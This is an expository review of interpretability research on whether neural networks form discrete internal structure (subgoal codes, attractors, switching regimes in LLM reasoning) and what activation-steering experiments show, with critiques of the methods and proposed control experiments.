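| Reinforcement learning on single actions | No metacontroller, so the base model learns by trying out actions |
| Gate always open | A new code at every step, including while the metacontroller trains |
| Joint training | A base model that was not frozen while the metacontroller trained |
| CompILE | Another way of dividing the recordings, which works from raw observations |

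The failure of the jointly trained version is consistent with its collapse to a single switch. The version with the gate always open is more informative, because it couldn't learn from its successes even though its initial success rate was also high. With a single reward at the end, the method has to identify which choices led to it. If each choice adds the same amount of independent noise to the update, an attempt with 300 choices has 75 times the noise variance of one with four. Kobayashi and colleagues give a more formal argument of this kind that learning from codes is more efficient than learning from single actions.

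Holding a code for many steps is therefore useful for learning. The experiment doesn't show that the gate has to open exactly when the subgoal changes, because it didn't include an alternative that holds each code equally long but switches at the wrong times. A researcher could test this by opening the normal metacontroller's gate at fixed intervals, with the same average number of openings.

The comparison with CompILE is also hard to interpret, because CompILE differs from the full method in several ways. For every method, the researchers kept the settings that gave the best median result in reinforcement learning. This is fair to the alternatives, but it means that rewards from the new task helped select the metacontroller, although its training used no labels or rewards.

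The new network can achieve high success after learning even though the inserted codes had a modest effect, because it can search for codes that work instead of relying on typical ones. It also adjusts the codes to the current situation, so a successful code may not mean "reach blue" in every layout. The result shows that a learner can control the base model effectively through eight numbers, but the base model may not use anything like these numbers when it predicts actions without steering.

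### Existing structure or a new input

Steering might work because the controller changes the base model's own estimate of the subgoal, so that the later layers respond as if the past had pointed to blue. Or the controller might supply a signal that the base model never produces but can respond to. The robot would walk to blue under either explanation.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a language model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one part of the state while leaving the written text as it was. In two versions of the task, the next state the model wrote followed from the altered state in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent after random changes of the same rank. When they also changed the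 next move, the answer changed accordingly, which shows that the model was using the altered value as a state and that the edit was not simply pushing it towards a fixed answer.

They also tested a common form of steering, which adds an average activation from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translation. In the two cases they examined, the added vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between activations with and without a correct demonstration. At this size, the vectors produced 54 and 82 per cent of the effect of copying the model's own activations in all the later layers. When the researchers reduced them to the natural size, less than 2 per cent remained. The researchers chose these cases because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common such oversized vectors are.

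*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate basins, that later layers pull slightly disturbed activations towards these basins, and that steering moves activations from one basin to another. This favours the view that steering uses structure already in the network. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost certainly produces an activation that no prompt can produce. This is compatible with that view because the proof concerns only exact equality. A steered activation could differ from every natural one in the tenth decimal place and still lie in a natural basin.

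The grid world allows an experiment that would decide between the two explanations for Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers. The observation shows the map and the agent's position, but not which colours the agent has visited. A researcher can therefore choose two recordings with the same map and agent position, one in which the agent has visited colour 0 and is heading for colour 1, and another in which it has visited colour 4 and is heading for colour 5. The current input is identical, so any difference between the activations at the steering layer comes from earlier steps.

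The researcher would copy the activation from the second recording into the first and measure how far the predicted move shifts from colour 1 towards colour 5. They would then apply the controller for 4-5 to the first recording, once at full strength and once scaled down to the size of the natural difference. If copying and the scaled-down controller both shift the prediction, the controller probably acts on something the base model already uses. If only the full-strength controller works, and its change is many times larger than the natural difference, that change is more likely to be a new input. Copying can also fail because the later layers can still look up the visit to colour 0, so the researcher should repeat the copying in all the later layers as a reference, as Shih and colleagues did.

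Kobayashi and colleagues trained the controllers only to improve the base model's predictions of actions, so a second measurement would use its prediction of the next observation. If a controller changes the predicted move from north to south, the predicted position should change from the cell north of the current one to the cell south of it. If it doesn't, the controller is acting on the choice of action, not on a subgoal that both predictions share.

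A change in both predictions could still come from an internal signal for "move south" rather than from a subgoal. To tell these apart, the researcher could use a layout in which the agent has just finished 0-1 and colours 4 and 6 both lie to the north, with paths that split after five cells. The researcher would activate the controller for 4-5 only during the first two steps, while the model processes a recording of the agent moving north. At the fork, an unsteered model should assign the two colours about equal probability, because the moves so far fit either one. If the steered model assigns colour 4 a clearly higher probability, it has kept the inserted subgoal after the steering stopped. If it assigns them equal probability, it has not, perhaps because it estimates the subgoal afresh from the observations at every step.

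## Whether the structure appears in networks trained on other tasks

Kobayashi and colleagues built both of their tasks out of subgoals and then looked for subgoals in the networks. If training generally produces discrete structure, the structure should also appear in networks trained on tasks that nobody designed to test for it. Researchers have examined recurrent networks that perform laboratory tasks, a network that solves box-pushing puzzles, and language models that write out their reasoning.

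### Groups of units for groups of tasks

Much of this work goes back to a network that Yang and colleagues trained in 2019 on 20 tasks, most of them common in experiments with monkeys. In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle and has to respond towards or away from it, sometimes only after a delay. An extra input indicates the current task throughout. For each task, the researchers measured how much the activity of each of the 256 recurrent units varied between stimuli. Units with similar profiles across tasks formed about 15 groups.

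The researchers then disabled (*lesioned*) one group at a time and tested the network on every task. One group was specialised for responses away from the stimulus, and two others were each specialised for decisions about one type of stimulus.

These groups consist of units rather than hidden states, so they don't match any of the four meanings of "discrete" set out earlier. A unit active only in certain tasks can still vary smoothly within them. The groups also depend on the network's design. Yang and colleagues trained 256 versions with different settings and found between 2 and 30 groups, the lowest and highest numbers their method allowed. The shape of the units' response mattered most. More than 80 per cent of networks with ReLU units, or a smooth version of them called softplus, had more than five groups. About 80 per cent of networks whose units' response levels off at high input,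 as tanh does, had only two.

### Motifs that several tasks share

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined what such networks compute. They trained networks of 256 units on 15 similar tasks. Apart from noise, the inputs stay constant within each period of a trial, such as the stimulus, the delay and the response, so the researchers could find the network's resting states in each period separately.

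In one task, the network has to store a direction after the stimulus disappears and then respond in that direction. During the delay, the network has a ring of resting states, with a different place on the ring for each direction. Activity pushed off the ring returns to it, but activity pushed along the ring stays at its new position. This *ring attractor* lets the network store 40° and 41° as different directions. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates in the space of hidden states so that its activity can drive the output.

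Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure a *dynamical motif*. In a network trained on many tasks, the tasks that require remembering a direction share the same ring. When unit activity could only be positive, each motif relied on particular groups of units, and lesioning one of these groups impaired only some of the tasks. Networks almost ten times as large also shared motifs, even without noise, so a shortage of units doesn't fully explain the sharing. A network that already had suitable motifs learned related new tasks quickly.

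The motifs combine discrete and graded structure. The network has a limited set of reusable parts, but one such part, a ring attractor, stores a quantity that can take any value on a circle.

The researchers also changed the input from "remember" to "respond" in steps of 5 per cent, producing intermediate inputs that never occur in a normal trial. In a network trained only on the memory task, the ring was present at every step and moved smoothly from one position to the other. So the network switches abruptly in a normal trial because its input changes abruptly.

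Another network had learned to respond either in the remembered direction or in the opposite one. While the stimulus was on, it had two stable resting states with an unstable one between them. In a one-dimensional example, the stable states are at −1 and 1, and the activity starts at 0. If the unstable state is at −0.1, the activity moves to 1, and if it is at 0.1, the activity moves to −1. A gradual change in the task input can therefore move the unstable state past the starting point and suddenly reverse the outcome. The network's resting states are good evidence for sharp switching, because its own dynamics move intermediate activity to one side or the other. In the coffee network, by contrast, Botvinick and Plaut demonstrated a sharp choice only at the output.

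### Later work on the same tasks

Later studies confirm that networks reuse parts, but these parts don't always change in the same way. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) examines a network trained on all 15 tasks and gradually varies the input that signals whether to wait or respond. At one end of the range, activity from different starting points converges on a single resting state. Near the other end, it forms a ring that retains the direction. The smooth change in input therefore creates a family of stable states, whereas the ring in the single-task network only moved.

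*The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* reports that networks tend to share attractors between tasks even when the experimenters minimise the influence of correlated inputs and outputs. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports that networks trained on the same task had more similar dynamics, but less similar connection strengths, when the task was more complex. The shared dynamics are therefore unlikely to be a chance result of one training run.

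Similar activity alone doesn't prove that two tasks use the same computation. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) gives an example of two small networks whose activity follows exactly the same path, although a disturbance to one unit reaches the other unit in only one of the networks. The study therefore traces disturbances through a network trained on the 15 tasks. Their effects remain fairly local in tasks that require an immediate response, but extend across the delay in memory tasks.

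All these networks get substantial help from their inputs. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which includes the 15 tasks in a test set for methods of analysing networks, notes that the inputs name the task and change abruptly between periods. The networks therefore don't have to discover the boundaries between periods, but they must still discover that the delay in one task calls for the same computation as the delay in another, which no input specifies.

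In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan asks whether such a network could control a robot. Kobayashi and colleagues' network does control a simulated robot, but it is a state-space model, so its recurrent layers probably can't have ring attractors.

### Continuous variables from yes-or-no answers

Discrete targets can lead a network to learn a continuous representation. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about a hidden point, such as whether it lies above a certain line. The networks received only a series of noisy observations, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function, and were never trained to output the point's coordinates.

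After t observations with noise of size σ, the best answer to one question is approximately the probability

p = Φ(d√t / σ),

where d is the distance from the line to the best estimate of the point, and negative on the "no" side. Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a normal distribution below a certain value. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the network has seen four observations. If the estimate is 0.05 above the line, the right answer is 0.69, and if it is 0.1 above, the right answer is 0.84. A network that gives these probabilities correctly must have information about the distance. In a plane, the distances to two lines that cross are enough to determine the point.

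Vafidis and colleagues prove that an ideal network must encode the best estimate of the point if there are at least as many independent questions as dimensions. The proof also requires noise, because without it the right answer is always exactly 0 or 1, which shows only which side of the line the point is on. In their experiments, recurrent networks stored the estimate in a two-dimensional continuous attractor. Transformers also learned the coordinates.

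Brandon and colleagues found nearly discrete values in networks with similar yes-or-no targets, but this is compatible with the result of Vafidis and colleagues. In the basic task Brandon and colleagues used, every angle within the same half of the circle requires the same answer, so the network can ignore the exact angle. In the task Vafidis and colleagues used, almost any two estimates require slightly different probabilities. In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, too, hidden states can merge completely only if they require the same outputs. Whether a network's states are discrete depends on which differences affect the right answers, not simply on whether the labels are discrete.

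### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network is a better test of whether a network can discover structure on its own, because it was given neither plans nor subgoals. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an eight-by-eight board, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over 250 million steps and has no built-in procedure for predicting the effects of its moves.

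The network has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square. A linear probe can use the numbers for a single square to predict which way the network will next push a box off that square, if at all. It did this much better than a probe on the raw board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

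Changing these representations steered the network towards other plans, so the network uses them. The plans appeared during training when the network began to benefit from extra computation before a move.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn to organise its behaviour over many steps without labels, but much weaker evidence that its plans are discrete. The board is already divided into squares, the design gives each square its own set of numbers, and the researchers chose the probe's five categories (up, down, left, right and never). If the network gradually shifted its preference from pushing left to pushing right, the arrow would still flip in a single step when one score overtook the other. A researcher could check this by plotting the scores themselves.

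### Fitting regimes to written reasoning

Language models are a test case further from the robot, because nobody divides their written reasoning into parts during training. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with versions given extra training in reasoning. The models, which have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, worked on mathematical problems and general exam questions.

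The researchers split each written solution into sentences and recorded the residual stream at the end of each one. A separate network compressed this into a shorter list of numbers, z. They then fitted a *switching dynamical system*, in which z follows one of several rules:

z(next) = A(s) z + b(s) + noise.

Here s is the current *regime*, and each regime has its own matrix A and vector b. For example, if z is a single number, one regime might have the rule z(next) = 0.5z + 1, which moves z toward 2, and another the rule z(next) = 0.5z − 1, which moves z toward −2. A table gives the probabilities of staying in each regime or moving to another. The fitting procedure estimates each regime's rule and which regime the system is in at each sentence.

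A model with more regimes always fits at least as well, so Harrasse and colleagues chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. We choose the model with the lowest value. Suppose z consists of three numbers and the model already has four regimes. Adding a fifth regime adds about 27 parameters. With 10,000 sentences, the fifth regime has to raise ln L by about 124, or 0.012 per sentence. With 100,000 sentences, the required increase falls to 0.0016 per sentence.

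The BIC therefore accepts smaller improvements as the amount of text grows. If z followed one smooth, curved rule, several linear rules could approximate it, as short straight lines approximate a curve, and the BIC would select more of them with more text. The BIC can choose between models with different numbers of regimes, but it doesn't test whether the language model has separate regimes.

### What changes after reasoning training

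The table gives averages for the original models and their reasoning versions. The effective number of regimes accounts for how evenly a model uses them. Persistence is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. The next column shows how far the transition probabilities are from equal, which Harrasse and colleagues treat as a measure of structure. The last column is calculated from the first two.

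| Model pair | Effective number of regimes | Persistence | Distance from equal probabilities | Persistence minus 1/number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen and QwQ, 32 billion | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

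The distance from equal probabilities rises substantially in three pairs and slightly in the fourth, and Harrasse and colleagues call this their most consistent evidence. But the last two columns are almost identical, and an example with five regimes shows why. Equal probabilities would be 0.2 each. If the system stays in its current regime with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, the distance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It is still 0.6 if one of the others has probability 0.14 and the remaining three have 0.02 each. The measure therefore contains almost no information about which regime follows which. It rises when a model has more regimes or stays in them longer, and the table already shows both.

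The difference is clearest when both versions have five regimes and the comparison includes only problems that both solved. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average stay in one regime rises from 2.86 sentences before reasoning training to 8.65 after it. In the smallest model, it rises from 2.18 to 4.73. Differences in accuracy can't explain this, but text length might, since reasoning models usually write much more. If a solution has the same stages but each takes three times as many sentences, stays will be three times as long. Measuring stays as a share of the whole text would show whether length explains the increase.

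The regimes are somewhat related to what the model is writing. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that another language model labelled as dealing with uncertainty, and 68 per cent of those it labelled as self-checking.

### What the controls rule out

Harrasse and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each solution before fitting the regimes. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on school mathematics, the average stay in a regime fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. Switching between regimes explained 6 percentage points more of the variation in z than a single linear rule when the sentences were in order, but 35 points less when they were shuffled. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences and not only on where the activations lie.

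But a gradual change would also pass this test. Suppose z rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 40 sentences. Dividing it at 0.5 gives two regimes of 20 sentences each. After shuffling, the average stay in a regime drops to about two sentences, even though the original sequence contained no abrupt switch.

The difference between original and reasoning models remained when the compression network no longer learned to place neighbouring sentences close together, and when the fitting procedure no longer favoured long stays in one regime, so neither of these choices in the analysis explains it. However, switching between regimes improved predictions less in the reasoning models than in the originals in all six comparisons that Harrasse and colleagues tabulate for two sets of mathematical problems. One would expect the opposite if reasoning training had made the regimes more distinct.

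### Changing the fit or changing the model

Harrasse and colleagues describe two experiments as causal tests, but only one changes what the language model does. The other, the *state swap*, keeps the recorded activations and assigns the fitted rules to the wrong regimes, which makes predictions of the next z worse. This shows that the rules differ and that it matters when each applies. A smooth curve divided into straight segments would give the same result, because each segment fits only its own part of the curve. The test therefore doesn't answer Kolen's objection that an observer can impose the divisions.

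The other experiment changes an original model's activations while it writes. Every 20 tokens (words or parts of words), the researchers identify the closest regime of the reasoning version, look up the most likely next regime, and push the residual stream in the direction the fitted rules predict. They tested this on problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the smallest Qwen model solved 60 per cent of those from school mathematics at least once in eight attempts, and the Llama model solved 46 per cent. The figures for other problem sets ranged from 22 to 33 per cent.

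The comparison value of zero is misleading, because the researchers selected problems that the model had not solved. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it will fail eight times in a row with probability 0.43. In eight new attempts without steering, it would succeed at least once with probability 0.57. The researchers don't report results for new unsteered attempts or for random pushes of the same size, so the benefit of steering is unknown.

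Even a real benefit from the intervention would be weak evidence about switching. The systems stay in their current regime about 80 per cent of the time, so the most likely next regime is usually the current one, and the intervention mostly pushes the model to stay in it.

Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to choose between partly written solutions, which improved accuracy in 11 of 12 settings. The regimes are therefore useful for prediction, but this result doesn't show what produced the solutions.

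### Clusters that fit poorly

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found much less distinct groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. The model moves through a grid, collects a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, reasoning in writing before each move. The task has clear parts, much like the robot's.

The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, sorted the averages into 12 clusters, and compared the clusters with labels for the sentence's purpose, such as reading the grid or working out a move. The normalised mutual information was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means the clusters contain no information about the labels and 1 means the two match exactly. If four equally common labels each corresponded to three equal clusters, the value would usually be about 0.72. A different method, which forms clusters only where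 points lie close together, classed 77.1 per cent of the sentences as noise.

One of the 12 clusters appeared in 14.0 per cent of the sentences where the model settled on a move, compared with 5.9 per cent of sentences at matched positions. Some activations therefore change around a decision, even though most sentences don't fall into separate groups.

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. On average, the probability of its eventual choice rose from 0.35 early on to 0.92 near the end. The preferred move changed six times before it settled, typically about halfway through. The researchers describe this as gradual stabilisation. But as with the slips in the coffee network, the average could rise gradually even if single decisions jumped suddenly at different times, so plots of single decisions would be better evidence.

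The researchers then tried to change the model's choice. Adding a sentence that recommended the second most likely move reversed the choice every time when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when it was at least 0.95. Steering the activations towards a particular move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. Copying the complete activations of up to 12 tokens from another decision worked in 20.8 per cent. The tested activations therefore held only part of what determined the move.

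### A signal that builds before a switch

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five language models to list as many animals as possible, a task in which switches between categories are easy to see. Like people, the models tend to name several animals from one category, such as sea animals, before moving to another. The researchers counted a switch when an animal shared no category with the one before it.

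The first analysis translated activations in the middle layers into the words the model was inclined to produce. A switch to another category became more likely as animals it had not yet named from the current category dropped out of the 25 strongest words. Words for the next category, such as "water", became more active before the switch and peaked when it happened. Words for other categories also became slightly more active beforehand, but dropped at the switch.

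In the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, a classifier could also predict switches regardless of category, scoring 0.72 from the activations just before the switch. The score is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen switch a higher value than a randomly chosen continuation, so guessing would score 0.5. At the switch itself, the score was 0.87. The signal rose as the model named more animals from the same category.

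Changing this signal also changed behaviour. Gemma normally switched category at 29 per cent of opportunities. Pushing the activations in one direction raised the rate to 70 per cent, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it to 7 per cent. The researchers compared these effects with those of random pushes of equal size, so this is better causal evidence than the steering by Harrasse and colleagues. The method worked less well in some models, especially for preventing switches.

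The signal's rise suggests a gradual build-up, but the signal is again an average, which could hide sudden jumps. The switch is discrete partly because of how the researchers defined it. They counted moving from "dolphin" to "dog" as a switch, although these two animals are more alike than many other pairs on the list.

### How all of this can be true

The results conflict less than they seem to, because activations can follow distinct regimes without forming clusters. If a number rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, a switching model can find two regimes, because the rise and the fall follow different rules. But the values don't form clusters, because the rise and the fall pass through the same ones. Harrasse and colleagues could therefore find useful regimes in activations that a clustering method would mostly label as noise.

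The measurements also differ. Okcu and colleagues averaged over the tokens in each sentence, whereas Harrasse and colleagues used only the last token and found that averaging made their regimes less distinct. Both analyses give one value per sentence, so a gradual change in the activations over 20 words within a sentence could look like a jump from one value to the next.

A language model also turns graded probabilities into a discrete record by choosing one token at each step and then reading that token as input. While it is listing sea animals, its tendency to switch categories can build up gradually. Once it has written "dog", the text contains a definite change of category, which can affect the model's later activations. The results of Okcu and colleagues support this account, because changing the text affected decisions much more than steering the activations did. A recurrent network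 without such a record has to preserve the choice in its hidden state.

The text may also explain some of the effect of reasoning training. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewards for complete solutions encourage a model to stay in one regime. But three of their four reasoning models were trained on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. These three may have learned to write in longer stages, and their activations may follow the text.

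In these studies, the best evidence for sharp switching is Driscoll and colleagues' network, which has two stable states and an unstable one between them. The best evidence for graded representations is the ring attractors and the coordinates learned from yes-or-no questions. In language models, the build-up before a switch and the slow settling of decisions somewhat favour graded change followed by a discrete choice of words. The fitted regimes are compatible with either view.

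Harrasse and colleagues compared the switching model only with a single linear rule, which can't follow a curve. A fairer test of the regimes would compare it with a single smooth, curved rule, using solutions not used to fit either model. The researchers could also record every token around a supposed switch. If regimes are real, the rule governing z should change within a few tokens in individual solutions, and the curved rule should predict those moments badly. If the curved rule predicts them equally well with no more parameters, the boundaries between regimes probably come from the analysis.
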